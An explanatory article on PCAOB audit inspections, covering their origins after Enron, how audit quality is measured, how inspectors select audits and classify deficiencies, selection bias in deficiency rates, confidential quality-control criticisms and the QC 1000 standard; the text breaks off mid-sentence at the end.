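# PCAOB inspections and whether regulator inspection raises audit quality

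## The problem inspection was meant to solve, and how audit quality is measured

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a US nonprofit corporation that oversees the accounting firms that audit public companies. Congress created it in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy trader Enron and the telephone company WorldCom, and its inspectors began work in June 2003. Before then, audit firms checked one another. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), the pressure to improve since then has led to substantially better audits. Researchers have spent two decades trying to establish whether this is true, which is hard partly because nobody outside an audit firm can directly observe how good an audit was.

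### What an audit opinion is

A company's managers prepare its accounts, and an outside accounting firm audits them. The firm then issues an audit opinion, a short signed report stating whether the accounts are fair in all material respects. "Material" means large enough to matter to an investor. The auditor tests samples of transactions rather than every one, asks banks and customers to confirm balances, and challenges the managers' estimates. It records what it tested, found and concluded in its work papers. An audit of one client for one year is called an engagement.

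In the United States, a company whose securities trade under the federal rules is called an issuer. *Auditing and Its Regulators*, a Congressional Research Service report, explains that an issuer must supply audited accounts when it registers to sell new securities and every year afterwards. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets, depends on those audits as much as investors do. In its 2002 reform proposal, *Framework for Enhancing the Quality of Financial Information Through Improvement of Oversight*, which Sarbanes-Oxley soon overtook, the SEC conceded that it receives far more financial information than its staff could meaningfully review.

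The issuer pays for the audit, although the audit is meant to benefit people who may doubt the issuer's managers. Christian Leuz, an accounting economist at the University of Chicago, describes two layered conflicts of interest (*Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*). Managers may want to flatter the accounts at investors' expense, and an auditor may want to keep the managers happy. The credibility of an audit opinion therefore depends on how independent and thorough the auditor is.

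Investors cannot judge the quality of an audit well. They receive an opinion in nearly standard wording, whether the firm spent 500 hours on the engagement or 5,000, and the work papers stay with the firm. Most companies would publish roughly correct accounts without an audit, so a careless audit usually ends the same way as a careful one. Bad work comes to light only if the accounts contained a large error and somebody later found it. Buyers who cannot recognise a better audit have little reason to pay more for one, so auditors have less reason to supply it. Lawsuits and concern for reputation give auditors a reason to do good work, but they take effect years late and only for the failures that surface.

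### Peer review before 2002

Congress had worried about this in the 1970s, when several large companies failed unexpectedly and others turned out to have bribed foreign officials. To show that the accounting profession could police itself, its national association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), set up the SEC Practice Section and the Public Oversight Board in 1977. Firms that joined the section agreed to have their work reviewed, and the board, made up of outsiders, oversaw the section.

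The Public Oversight Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002) describes how, every three years, another accounting firm examined a member firm's quality-control system. The reviewer read the firm's policies on training, independence and supervision, and checked a sample of engagements to see whether staff followed them. It then issued an unmodified (clean), modified or adverse report, often with a letter suggesting improvements, and an AICPA committee put the papers in a public file. A clean report covered only the system and gave no assurance about any single audit. In the 2000–2001 cycle, 368 firms were reviewed.

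The reviewed firm was its reviewer's client, so the reviewer had the same kind of conflict of interest as an auditor has with the company it audits. The SEC reported that critics regarded reviews among the few large firms as "one hand washes the other". In 2000 an expert panel on audit effectiveness recommended that reviewers treat the Public Oversight Board as their client instead of the reviewed firm, but the AICPA declined. *The Accounting Profession* (2002), a study by GAO, Congress's audit office, records that the panel also thought the quality-control standards were so general that a firm with weak practices could still pass. The disciplinary system could not subpoena documents or witnesses, and its heaviest penalty, expulsion from the AICPA, did not stop an accountant from auditing public companies.

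The profession also controlled the Public Oversight Board's funding. In January 2000 the SEC announced that an internal investigation at PricewaterhouseCoopers had found more than 8,000 breaches of the rules that keep auditors independent of their clients. The Board began preparing special reviews of how well the large firms complied with those rules, and in May the SEC Practice Section refused to pay for them. The SEC had already lost confidence in peer review by then. Its 1999 annual report left out a sentence, included for years, that praised the effect of peer review on firms' quality control.

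In the autumn of 2001, Deloitte & Touche was finishing its triennial peer review of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Less than a week before the closing meeting, Enron announced that it would restate (withdraw and correct) four years of audited accounts. Deloitte extended its review to Andersen's Houston office and to the types of transactions being restated. It did not examine the Enron audits, because peer review rules typically excluded audits that were the subject of a lawsuit. Deloitte gave Andersen a clean report. Public Oversight Board staff spent about 700 hours supervising the review, and the Board reported that they agreed with Deloitte's conclusion. Robert Kueppers of Deloitte, in the SEC Historical Society's *Robert J. Kueppers* (2020), recalled being "a little bit on the hot seat" over the signature on that report.

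One clean report on one firm does not prove that peer review did no good on average, and the Public Oversight Board still believed that it improved audits. But nearly every firm that audited public companies belonged to the scheme, so there was no unreviewed group to compare them with. The exclusion rule was more damning because it kept reviewers away from the engagements with the strongest evidence of failure.

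In January 2002 the SEC's chairman announced a plan to replace the Public Oversight Board without consulting it, and its members voted three days later to disband. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice on June 15, and the firm had stopped auditing by the end of August (Congressional Research Service, 2002). (The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.) Reform had lost momentum in Congress until news of the WorldCom fraud broke in late June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Accountability*. President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on July 30.

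### The board that Congress created

The Act gave a single board the work that a former member of the Public Oversight Board had described to senators as spread over "a bewildering array of monitoring groups" (Senate Banking Committee, *Public Company Accounting Reform and Investor Protection Act of 2002*, 2002). The SEC's *Audit Regulators and Cliff Hangers* (2022), by Commissioner Hester Peirce, lists the new board's four functions. Firms must register with the board before they audit an issuer. The board writes the standards for those audits. Its staff inspect registered firms by reading the work papers from a selection of their audits. They inspect a firm every year if it audits more than 100 issuers and at least once every three years otherwise. The board can also investigate and punish firms and individual accountants.

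The PCAOB gets most of its money from an annual fee on issuers, in proportion to their market value. Audit firms therefore cannot cut off its funding, as they did with the special reviews of 2000. The SEC appoints the five board members, approves the budget, the fee and the standards, and keeps its own power to discipline auditors.

Under the Act, issuers still pay their own auditors, but inspection lets a regulator that neither party chose review the audit work papers.

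### Stand-ins for audit quality

*A review of archival auditing research* (DeFond and Zhang, 2014) defines higher audit quality as greater assurance that the financial reporting is of high quality. Databases do not record assurance, so researchers use proxies, which are measurable quantities that should move with it. The proxies in the table recur throughout the research on inspection, and two of them need defining. Internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) means the client's own checks against errors in its accounts, on which the auditor of a larger issuer also gives an opinion. Accruals are the part of profit not yet received or paid in cash, such as a sale on credit, and managers have some latitude in estimating them.

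| Proxy | Definition | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Restatements | The company corrects accounts it has already published | Errors that nobody ever discovers |
| Going-concern opinions | The auditor warns of substantial doubt that the client will survive the next year | Everything about audits of healthy clients |
| Reported material weaknesses | The company or its auditor discloses an ICFR flaw serious enough that a material error could go uncaught | Flaws that exist but that a lax auditor overlooks |
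| Abnormal accruals | Accruals above or below what a statistical model predicts for a company of that size and growth | Manipulation that the model treats as normal, while honest but unusual business looks suspect |
| Audit fees | What the client pays for the audit | Whether the money bought more testing or only reflects risk or market power |
| Audit hours | Time the firm spent on the engagement | Whether staff spent the time where errors were likely |

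Several measures of audit quality can move in either direction when audits improve. A stricter auditor may report more material weaknesses in the first year and fewer later, once the client has repaired its controls. DeFond and Zhang also stress that audit quality is hard to separate from the company's own systems and character, and a well-run company makes any auditor look good.

In *Measuring audit quality* (2021), Shivaram Rajgopal, Suraj Srinivasan and Xin Zheng collected 45 kinds of alleged audit deficiency from 141 SEC enforcement releases and 153 securities class actions, and tested which proxies predicted them. Restatements predicted all of the six most frequent allegations, and audit fees as a share of the total fees the client paid its auditor predicted five. The researchers concluded that the best proxy depends on the setting and the deficiency. This is a good reason to give restatements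 more weight than the other proxies, though perhaps not as much as the result suggests. Regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers often begin from a restatement, so some of the agreement may come from how the cases were selected.

### Comparing changes with changes

Even a perfect measure would leave the question of what audits would have looked like without inspection. Most of the research answers it with a method known as difference-in-differences. Suppose inspectors start visiting the auditors of 1,000 companies and leave the auditors of another 1,000 alone, and suppose the share of companies that later restate their accounts develops like this (the numbers are invented):

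| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients of inspected auditors | 10% | 7% | −3 points |
| Clients of uninspected auditors | 8% | 7% | −1 point |

Difference-in-differences takes the change in the inspected group and subtracts the change in the uninspected group: (7 − 10) − (7 − 8) = −2. The uninspected group's one-point fall is an estimate of what would have happened without inspection, perhaps because the economy improved, so the estimated effect of inspection is a fall of two points. Using only the top row would give a fall of three points, and comparing the two groups only afterwards would give no effect, because both are at 7%.

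The calculation assumes that without inspection the top row would also have fallen by one point, to 9%. Researchers call this the parallel trends assumption. They can't observe whether it holds, but they can check whether the two groups moved together for several years beforehand.

The assumption fails if something else affected only one group at the same time, and Sarbanes-Oxley changed many things at once. The estimate can also be wrong because of spillover, which occurs when inspecting some audits changes others that aren't inspected. If the uninspected auditors in the example improved because they feared being next, inspection also caused their one-point gain. The true effect on the inspected group is then three points, but the estimate is two.

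Leuz, Brandon Gipper and Mark Maffett took advantage of the staged introduction of inspections. The four largest firms had a limited inspection in 2003, and full inspections began in 2004, annually for the larger firms and every three years for the small ones. The study measured how strongly share prices respond to an earnings surprise, which is not one of the proxies in the table, reasoning that investors react more to numbers they believe. Leuz reports that the response grew significantly for clients of newly inspected auditors relative to the comparison companies, and that other parts of Sarbanes-Oxley do not appear to explain it. This is evidence about what investors believed, but it does not show whether the audits improved, since an official inspector might reassure people without changing much.

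### Deterrence, learning and exclusion

Even a sound estimate of the effect doesn't explain how inspection produced it. The SEC's 2002 proposal suggested possible explanations. Oversight was meant to strengthen audit practice and to detect and deter weaknesses, and the old system had no power to suspend incompetent auditors.

If inspection works through deterrence, auditors work harder because an inspector might read the file and a bad finding would lose them clients, money or their registration. Audits should then improve on every engagement that inspectors might pick, including those they never open, and the improvement should shrink if the chance of selection or the penalty falls. But deterrence motivates auditors to do the work inspectors will notice, which may or may not be the work that finds errors.

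Inspections can raise audit quality by helping firms learn, even without a threat of punishment. For example, inspectors point out that a team relied on a client's spreadsheet without testing it, and the firm changes its training. Improvement from learning should come after the findings arrive, be concentrated in the areas they covered, and last even if inspections stopped. Peer review already offered similar feedback through its letters of comments.

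Exclusion raises average audit quality by removing weak auditors, even if the remaining ones don't improve. If eight of ten equal-sized auditors have restatements at 5% of their clients and the other two at 20%, the average is 8%. If the two weak auditors leave the market and their clients move to the others, the average drops to 5%, provided the new clients are no more error-prone than the old. Researchers can separate this effect from the other mechanisms by following only auditors who stayed throughout.

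## How the PCAOB chooses audits and what counts as a deficiency

Inspections can deter or teach auditors only through the files that inspectors open and the faults they record. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) gives a fairly full account of how its staff chose which audits to inspect at KPMG, one of the four largest US audit firms, and what they found missing from the files.

### Choosing the audits

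The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 issuer clients every year. These include Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG, PricewaterhouseCoopers, BDO, Grant Thornton and some US firms outside the big international networks. Inspectors generally pick a firm's most recently completed audits, according to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Procedures*. Smaller firms can go three years between inspections, so inspectors never review many of the audits they sign in that time.

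The inspectors reviewed 64 KPMG audits, mostly of accounts for financial years ending in 2024. KPMG had separately told them of possible breaches of the independence rules at 17 clients, about 2% of its issuer audits, which implies a total of roughly 850. On that estimate, the inspectors reviewed about one in 13 of KPMG's issuer audits.

PCAOB staff chose 48 of the 64 audits based on risk. They form their own view of which companies' accounts are more likely to contain a material error, and they also weigh other characteristics of the issuer and the audit firm. They picked another 12 at random to keep the process unpredictable. Otherwise, the partner in charge of a large, profitable, low-risk client could be fairly sure that the audit wouldn't be inspected. A "target team", which examines a few current topics across firms, picked the last four. One of its topics in 2025 was audit work that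 firms had sent to offshore service centres.

The inspected firm has no say in which audits are selected. The PCAOB also keeps its choices secret beforehand, because a firm with advance warning could rework the files. KPMG staff did this in the 2010s using stolen lists of planned inspections.

Audit firms may gain a little more influence over which audits are inspected. In April 2026 the PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, told an advisory group that inspectors should draw on each firm's internal assessments of which clients are risky, and that this could mean inspecting more audits (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program*, 2026). The argument for the change is that firms know their clients far better than the PCAOB does. The risk is that a firm whose ratings influence selection has a reason to rate its awkward clients as safe. The PCAOB could check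 the ratings by selecting some audits at random. If deficiencies were as common among clients rated safe as among those rated risky, it would know that the ratings were of little use.

### From the work papers to the published report

Inspectors review a few focus areas of each audit rather than repeating the audit or reading the whole file. They generally choose parts of the accounts that are large, complex, likely to contain a material error, or a frequent source of earlier findings. At KPMG they looked at revenue in 43 of the 64 audits, inventory in 20 and acquisitions of other businesses in 11.

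J. Robert Brown Jr., then a PCAOB board member, described the fieldwork in a 2020 speech, *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass*. Inspectors interview the audit team and may read the company's SEC filings, press releases, earnings calls and news coverage alongside the auditor's work papers. They spend a few days to a few weeks on an engagement, depending on its size and complexity.

When something appears to be missing, the inspectors raise it with the firm and may look at more documents. If they still suspect a deficiency, they describe the problem in a comment form, and the firm can reply in writing. The PCAOB then decides whether to include the matter in the inspection report.

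The firm can object again when it sees the draft, and has 30 days to challenge any finding. George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's general counsel's office, explains on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that the board can then change the report as it sees fit. After the board issues the final report, section 104 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gives the firm up to 30 more days to ask the SEC to review findings before they become public. The SEC can refuse. If it takes the case, it applies the "arbitrary and capricious" standard in its Rule 140, which means it can't overturn a finding that has a reasoned basis just because it prefers a different answer. In the meantime, the PCAOB publishes the uncontested parts of the report unless the SEC orders otherwise.

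The PCAOB attaches a firm's response to the published inspection report, but if the firm asks, it routinely keeps confidential any comments on points it dropped from the draft. Readers therefore cannot tell how many findings a firm persuaded the PCAOB to drop, or whether the firm was right. This matters more if firms object more often, and Kramer quotes a July 2026 memo in which the law firm King & Spalding advises audit firms that the chances of a successful challenge have never been better.

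The process is also slow. The PCAOB published its report on KPMG, dated May 21, 2026, on August 13 of that year, and the report covered audits of accounts that had mostly closed in 2024.

### Parts I.A, I.B and I.C

The public portion of an inspection report sorts its findings into three parts.

| Part | Definition | Example from KPMG's 2025 inspection |
|---|---|---|
| I.A | Deficiencies so significant that, in the PCAOB's view, the firm lacked sufficient appropriate audit evidence for its opinion on the accounts, on ICFR or on both when it issued that opinion | The firm tested no controls over whether certain inventory existed |
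| I.B | Failures to comply with PCAOB standards or rules, other than failures to obtain enough evidence for an opinion and breaches of independence rules | An audit report described procedures that the firm had not performed |
| I.C | Apparent failures to comply with the rules that keep auditors independent of their clients | The firm reported prohibited investments in audit clients |

In the definition of Part I.A, "sufficient" refers to the amount of evidence and "appropriate" to its relevance and reliability. After inspectors point out a gap, a firm may do the missing work and find nothing wrong with the accounts. The finding still stands, because the firm did not have that evidence when it signed the opinion.

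Before June 2020 the public reports had no Part I.B and contained only the most serious kind of finding. Brown regretted that the rest had ended up "on the cutting room floor". Many Part I.B findings concern what the auditor told the client's audit committee (the directors who oversee the audit) or when it completed its files. Some are more embarrassing, such as the finding that KPMG, in five audits, assured the audit committee in writing that it had identified no significant deficiencies in the company's controls. An ICFR audit is not thorough enough to support that statement.

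The numbers in Part I.C depend heavily on how thoroughly a firm looks for its own breaches. Inspectors found one apparent breach at KPMG, a service that an audit committee had not approved in advance, while KPMG's own monitoring found 19 over twelve months. The PCAOB warns against using these numbers to compare firms, and says an apparent breach does not necessarily mean that the auditor lacked objectivity.

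The reports identify clients only as "Issuer A", "Issuer B" and so on, usually with their industry. Brown wanted the PCAOB to reconsider this, because a firm that feared having a particular client named would have a strong reason to avoid deficiencies. The PCAOB keeps Part II, which covers the firm's quality-control system, confidential unless the firm fails to fix the problems within twelve months.

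### Too little evidence, wrong accounts and failed audits

A Part I.A deficiency is a fault in the auditor's evidence, whereas a misstatement is a fault in the company's accounts, such as a wrong figure or a missing disclosure. An audit failure usually means that an auditor approved materially wrong accounts after doing less work than the standards require. The table shows the possible combinations of deficiency and misstatement when the auditor has signed a clean opinion.

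| | Accounts materially right | Accounts materially wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Enough evidence | Sound audit | Misstatement that a proper audit missed, for instance because of skilful forgery |
| Too little evidence | Deficiency without a misstatement | Audit failure |

Real audits can be hard to place in this table. One example from the KPMG report is the audit of Issuer E, a health care company. The company first recorded its inventory at standard cost, the amount it expected each item to cost, and periodically adjusted the total to actual cost. The inspectors found that KPMG, which was auditing the company for the first time, had not tested whether finished goods, unfinished goods and certain raw materials were recorded at actual cost. KPMG had tested a control, the company's own review of the differences between standard and actual costs, but had not evaluated what the reviewers did to check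 that their information was accurate and complete.

Suppose (the figures are invented) that the company had two million unsold items with a standard cost of $10 each, and that they really cost $8. Inventory should then be $16 million, but without the adjustment the accounts would show $20 million. Costs in inventory do not count as expenses until the goods are sold, so that year's profit would be $4 million too high. The company may have made the adjustment correctly, in which case the accounts were right. The finding establishes only that KPMG signed without knowing whether they were right.

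Inspectors usually cannot determine whether a company's accounts are misstated, because they have only the documents the auditor kept and what the company has published, with no direct access to its managers or books. The PCAOB therefore cautions that a deficiency does not necessarily mean that the accounts are materially misstated or that the company has an undisclosed material weakness. A deficiency is also not a ruling that the auditor broke the law or deserves punishment, although inspectors can refer a case to the PCAOB's enforcement staff or to the SEC.

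The PCAOB has a category for audits in which the opinion proved wrong. It covers audits where the inspection led the company to restate its accounts, or led the firm to withdraw or revise its opinion on internal control over financial reporting (ICFR). None of KPMG's eight Part I.A audits in 2025 fell into it. The category excludes restatements unrelated to the inspection, so the absence of a firm's audits from it is only weak evidence that the accounts were right. It also excludes smaller corrections. In each of the 2023 and 2024 inspections of KPMG, one review led a client to correct earlier figures in a later filing.

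Restatements after inspections are rare at other large firms as well. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the Center for Audit Quality, the audit profession's association, counts one among the 312 audits that the PCAOB reviewed in 2025 at the six largest firms. The counts for each firm in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) imply that 39 of those audits had a Part I.A deficiency, so about one deficient audit in forty ended in a restatement. The association fairly concludes that a finding rarely means investors received wrong numbers. Most accounts would be roughly right without any audit, so even a worthless audit would seldom lead to a restatement. The missing evidence still matters because a few accounts are wrong, and neither the auditor nor the inspector knows in advance which ones.

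### The objection from professional judgment

Auditors often complain that a finding is only a difference of professional judgment. Auditing standards seldom specify how many invoices to test or how far to challenge a forecast. A partner who knows the client well may decide that ten invoices are enough, while an inspector who has spent a week with the file may think 25 were necessary. If the accounts turn out to be right, the partner can fairly ask why the inspector's view should prevail. The PCAOB's own judgments also seem to vary. Nearly 70 people and organisations commented on the board's strategic planning, and according to Logothetis, in *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, one clear theme was that they wanted more consistency in how it evaluates findings.

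Inspectors ask whether the audit file held enough evidence to support the opinion on the day the firm signed it, not whether they would have run the audit the same way. A firm that made a reasoned choice to do less should be able to point to its reasons and to the work it did perform, and it has several chances to do so in the interviews and on the comment form.

KPMG's eight Part I.A audits allow a rough check on which side is right. In five of them (Issuers A, B, C, E and H), the PCAOB found at least one point that the firm had not tested at all. At Issuer A, an industrial company that sold several goods or services under one contract, KPMG tested neither the controls over how the company divided the price among them nor the division itself. When a firm has done no testing, the dispute cannot be over whether it should have tested 25 invoices instead of ten. Someone still had to judge that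 the point was important enough to need testing, but the auditor's position is much weaker.

The complaint fits the other three audits better. Issuer D, a financial company, had hired a specialist to help value certain assets. KPMG checked the specialist's skill and ties to the company, read the specialist's memorandum and compared some of the assumptions with the company's valuation policy. The inspectors concluded that this work did not show whether the main assumptions were reasonable. They have a good case, since KPMG had classed the valuation as a significant risk, but reasonable auditors could disagree about how much more the firm needed to do.

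Much of the disagreement is about controls. An auditor can gather evidence by testing the numbers (substantive testing) or by testing the company's checks on those numbers. It must test the checks to give an opinion on internal control over financial reporting (ICFR). In three of KPMG's eight audits (Issuers F, G and H), the deficiencies concerned only the ICFR opinion, and the inspectors did not fault the evidence for the accounts. The most common findings at KPMG were that the firm tested a control inadequately, tested no control that addressed a particular risk, or tested an account too little. At BDO and Grant Thornton, Ho and Flook report, the most common findings concerned the testing of estimates and of the data or reports used in substantive testing. Estimates leave the most room for honest disagreement, while relying on a client's spreadsheet without checking it is harder to defend.

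Under the evidence test, an auditor who did the work well but documented it poorly may receive the same finding as one who never did it, so a Part I.A deficiency can overstate how poor the audit was.

### What the inspected audits reveal about the rest

Even if every finding were indisputable, the deficiency rate among inspected audits would differ from the rate among all audits. Suppose a firm has 1,000 audits, and 40% of the 100 risky ones and 10% of the other 900 are flawed. The firm then has 40 + 90 = 130 flawed audits, or 13%. If the PCAOB inspected only the risky audits, 40% of the inspected audits would be flawed.

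Inspectors review 50 of the risky audits and 10 of the others. They can expect to find 50 × 0.4 = 20 flawed audits among the risky ones and 10 × 0.1 = 1 among the others. The published rate would be 21 out of 60, or 35%, nearly three times the true share. This gap arises even though the inspectors have made no mistake, because the audits they opened differ systematically from the ones they did not. Statisticians call this selection bias.

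Choosing riskier audits biases the deficiency rate upward, but it finds more problems. If the inspectors had picked all 60 audits at random, they would have expected to find about eight flawed ones instead of 21, and the firm would have had far fewer errors to correct. A change in the mix of audits can move the rate even when the firm's work has stayed the same. With 30 risky audits and 30 others, the inspectors would expect 12 + 3 = 15 flawed audits, and the rate would drop from 35% to 25%.

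An outsider who knew each group's size and rate of flawed audits could correct the bias by weighting the rates by size: 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 10% = 13%. But ten ordinary audits are too few to estimate their rate. If 10% of such audits are flawed, inspectors who open ten of them will find no flaws about one time in three, and the outsider would then estimate that none of the firm's ordinary audits were flawed.

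In 2025 all eight of KPMG's deficient audits were among the 48 that inspectors had chosen for risk. Across the 2023 to 2025 inspections, 31 of the 139 audits chosen for risk had a Part I.A deficiency (22%), against 5 of the 47 chosen at random or by the target team (11%). The gap is in the expected direction, but five deficient audits are too few to measure it well, and in 2023 alone the two rates were nearly equal (11 of 43 against 4 of 15). The PCAOB says its selections are not a representative sample of the firm's audits.

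Inspectors read only parts of an audit file, so the published deficiency rate can understate the share of flawed audits among those selected. An inspector who reads the revenue and inventory sections, for example, will miss a serious flaw in the pensions section. Nobody outside the PCAOB can say how much this offsets the upward effect of focusing on risky clients.

These cautions also apply to the PCAOB's national figures. In October 2026 its staff published an update on the 2025 inspections. Jha (2026) reports in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* that inspectors examined parts of 780 audits at 143 firms and found Part I.A deficiencies in 23%, down from 38% in 2024. There were also fewer findings in several areas that had long been troublesome. A year earlier, the PCAOB (2025) reported reviewing more than 800 audits at 171 firms.

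The six largest firms accounted for 312 of the 780 audits, and the other 137 firms averaged between three and four each. At a firm where inspectors review four audits, a single flawed one raises the deficiency rate from zero to 25%.

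## Quality-control criticisms and the twelve months to fix them

When inspectors find that an audit team tested too little, the fault may lie with the team or with the firm that trained and supervised it. Part II of an inspection report covers the firm's quality-control system, meaning everything the firm does to make its audits meet the standards, whichever team performs them. The system includes hiring, training, supervision, the choice of clients, how the firm sets partners' pay, and internal inspections of some finished audits. It also includes the engagement quality review, in which a partner from outside the team checks the main judgments before the firm signs the audit report.

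PCAOB Chairman Logothetis blamed Andersen's failure at Enron on its quality control in remarks to an investor advisory group in April 2026 (Ho, 2026, *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors*). He said Andersen's technical specialists told the signing partner what the correct accounting was, but the firm left the final decision to him, and he ignored them. On this account, any Andersen client with a stubborn partner ran the same risk.

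### From flawed audits to a flawed system

Inspectors examine some parts of a firm's quality-control system directly, but they judge it mostly from the firm's audits. In a June 2026 speech covered in CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*, Logothetis said that inspectors draw conclusions about the whole system from a non-statistical sample of audits, with little direct testing of the system.

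The inference is strongest when the same fault appears in unrelated audits. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 2% of teams at a well-run firm forget to check the data in a client's spreadsheet, and that inspectors review this step in 60 audits. They should expect about one lapse. The chance of five or more is below 1%, so five lapses suggest a cause that the teams share, such as an audit template that omits the step. Real cases are less clear-cut because inspectors favour risky audits, where lapses are probably more common. At a small firm where they inspect three audits, a single lapse could come from a bad system or from one team's mistake.

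Inspection staff look for a common cause even when their criticisms concern different areas of the audit. The PCAOB's *Additional Insights on the Remediation Process* (2023) gives the example of a firm criticised one year for how it tested assumptions in acquisitions and the next for how it tested assumptions in estimates. Staff would probably treat the later criticism as a repeat, because in both cases the firm tested assumptions badly.

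### The procedure

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars the PCAOB from publishing a quality-control criticism if the firm addresses it to the board's satisfaction within twelve months of the report's date. During that time the firm looks for the cause, changes its practices and sends the inspection staff evidence of the changes. Staff expect firms with annual inspections to share a preliminary plan within 60 days. After the deadline, staff evaluate the changes and make a recommendation to the board, which decides on each criticism separately. If the board finds that the firm has not satisfactorily addressed a criticism, the firm has 30 days to ask the SEC for a review. Unless the SEC overturns the decision, the PCAOB publishes the criticism.

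PCAOB staff set out a typical timetable in slides for outside advisers in summer 2026. The last row applies the longest delay they reported to the same example.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2024 | The client's financial year ends |
| April to August 2025 | Inspectors review the audit |
| March 31, 2026 | Date of the inspection report, with a secret Part II |
| March 31, 2027 | The firm's twelve months run out |
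| July to December 2027 | The board decides, if it meets the staff's proposed target |
| March 2030 | The board decides, if it takes three years, as it sometimes has |

Staff judge a remedy by whether it changes something, responds to the criticism, is suitably designed and scoped, is in operation by the deadline, and works or at least looks likely to work. Some projects, such as new audit software, can run past the deadline if the firm has a plan and can show real progress.

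Under the test quoted in the PCAOB's *Discussion Draft Staff Guidelines for Developing a Satisfactory Remediation Plan*, a firm must have made "substantial, good-faith progress" but need not have fixed its problems completely. The board can therefore approve strong remedies even if inspectors find the same kind of fault again, but good results at the next inspection cannot make up for a badly designed remedy. This is a sensible way to treat small samples, since a good year may be luck. But it also means that investors cannot take the board's silence about a firm as evidence that its flaws are gone.

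The PCAOB staff's *Analysis of Satisfactory and Unsatisfactory Remediation Determinations* covers decisions on 34 firms, 19 inspected annually and 15 inspected every three years. First-time criticisms were far more likely than repeated ones to end in a satisfactory decision. Training alone rarely settled a repeated criticism. In one unsuccessful case, only two of a firm's seven engagement quality reviewers attended the course meant to improve their reviews. In another, the firm asserted without evidence that all staff exercised due professional care. Firms did better when they hired an experienced reviewer, cut partners' workloads or made a new template compulsory. The analysis is useful on what satisfies the board, but it is much weaker evidence on which remedies improve audits because it includes no success rates and no measure of later audit quality.

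### Deloitte and the price of secrecy

In October 2011 Deloitte & Touche became the first of the four largest firms to have its Part II published, because the PCAOB was not satisfied with how the firm had responded to the criticisms in it. In that text, from a May 2008 report on the 2007 inspection, the PCAOB criticised a culture that tolerated audits based largely on what the client's managers said, without enough critical analysis or objective evidence.

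Deloitte's twelve months ran out in May 2009, and the board published the criticism almost two and a half years later. In the meantime, Deloitte signed two rounds of calendar-year audits, and investors relied on them without knowing about the criticism. When investors read it, it described the firm as it had been four years earlier, and they could not tell how much still applied. The board published its Part II criticisms of KPMG from the 2014 and 2015 inspections together in January 2019, after a similar delay.

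There is a good argument for keeping criticisms secret at first. A firm that traces bad audits to overworked partners can tell the PCAOB so without also telling rivals and plaintiffs' lawyers. Because the firm can still avoid publication, it has a reason to spend money on repairs. If the PCAOB published every criticism immediately, firms would be embarrassed whatever they did next and would have more reason to fight over each sentence. The threat of publication depends on clients caring about the published text.

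Because these criticisms can stay confidential, investors rely on auditors whose current weaknesses they can't see. They also can't tell a firm that received no criticisms from one that received ten and persuaded the board that it was making progress. Nobody can measure whether the benefits of confidentiality outweigh these harms, because Congress gave every firm the same protection and researchers have no group without it to compare.

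However, the twelve months that Congress allowed for fixes account for less than a third of the 41 months between Deloitte's report and its publication. The staff's proposed target of four to nine months for a decision would remove most of the remaining delay and leave firms the same incentive to fix problems. The staff are also considering what more the PCAOB could legally publish about a criticism that a firm has failed to fix.

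### Do the criticisms identify worse firms?

In *The Economic Consequences of Audit Firms' Quality Control System Deficiencies*, the accounting researcher Daniel Aobdia used PCAOB data and found that firmwide criticisms were associated with worse audits, mainly where the criticism concerned how staff performed audits. Larger firms with more criticisms of their organisation also spent more hours on each engagement. Aobdia reported in an earlier abstract of the study that their fees were no higher, so they earned less per hour. He was a research fellow at the PCAOB at the time, and outsiders cannot easily repeat the study because most of the criticisms remain secret.

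At these firms, extra hours went with worse quality, even though researchers often treat longer audits as better ones. Teams were perhaps redoing work or making up for poor planning. The extra hours give a badly organised firm a commercial reason to improve, whether or not the PCAOB threatens to publish its criticisms.

Inspectors infer many quality-control criticisms from bad audits, so firms with bad audits would collect more criticisms even if their quality-control systems were not the cause. The link between criticisms and worse audits is therefore limited evidence that poor quality control causes bad audits, and it does not establish that fixing a criticism improves later audits.

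In *Consequences of Low-Quality Audits for Engagement Partners*, Aobdia and Petacchi studied years in which the public did not know which partner had led an audit. After a client restated its accounts, firms tended to replace the partner on that engagement and on the partner's other engagements, where the clients had restated nothing. Those other clients may not have known about the restatement, so the pressure for a change probably came from inside the firm. This is fairly good evidence that firms' internal discipline has some effect.

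### QC 1000

Until December 15, 2026, the PCAOB judges firms by quality-control standards that the profession wrote before 2002 and that the expert panel of 2000 criticised as too general. The replacement, QC 1000, requires a firm to identify the risks to the quality of its own audits, design a system to deal with them, evaluate the system every year and report its conclusion to the PCAOB.

The board adopted QC 1000 in May 2024, and the SEC approved it that September. Peirce (2024) objected that the SEC was rushing and that every registered firm would have to design a compliant system, including the many that audit no issuers or broker-dealers. The standard was due to take effect in December 2025, but in August 2025 the PCAOB postponed it by a year.

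Audit firms wanted both the delay and a lighter standard. According to the PCAOB's *Supplemental Request for Comment* (2026), they complained that detailed rules on roles, documentation and evaluation dates added cost without matching gains in quality, and that foreign firms might give up their registration. Most commenters in 2026 wanted the PCAOB to move closer to the international standard that many firms already follow. Two investor groups, the CFA Institute and the Council of Institutional Investors, had accepted the delay but warned the PCAOB not to use it as a reason for broader revisions.

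The board nevertheless amended the standard on September 9, 2026. The PCAOB (2026) listed the changes, of which these matter most:

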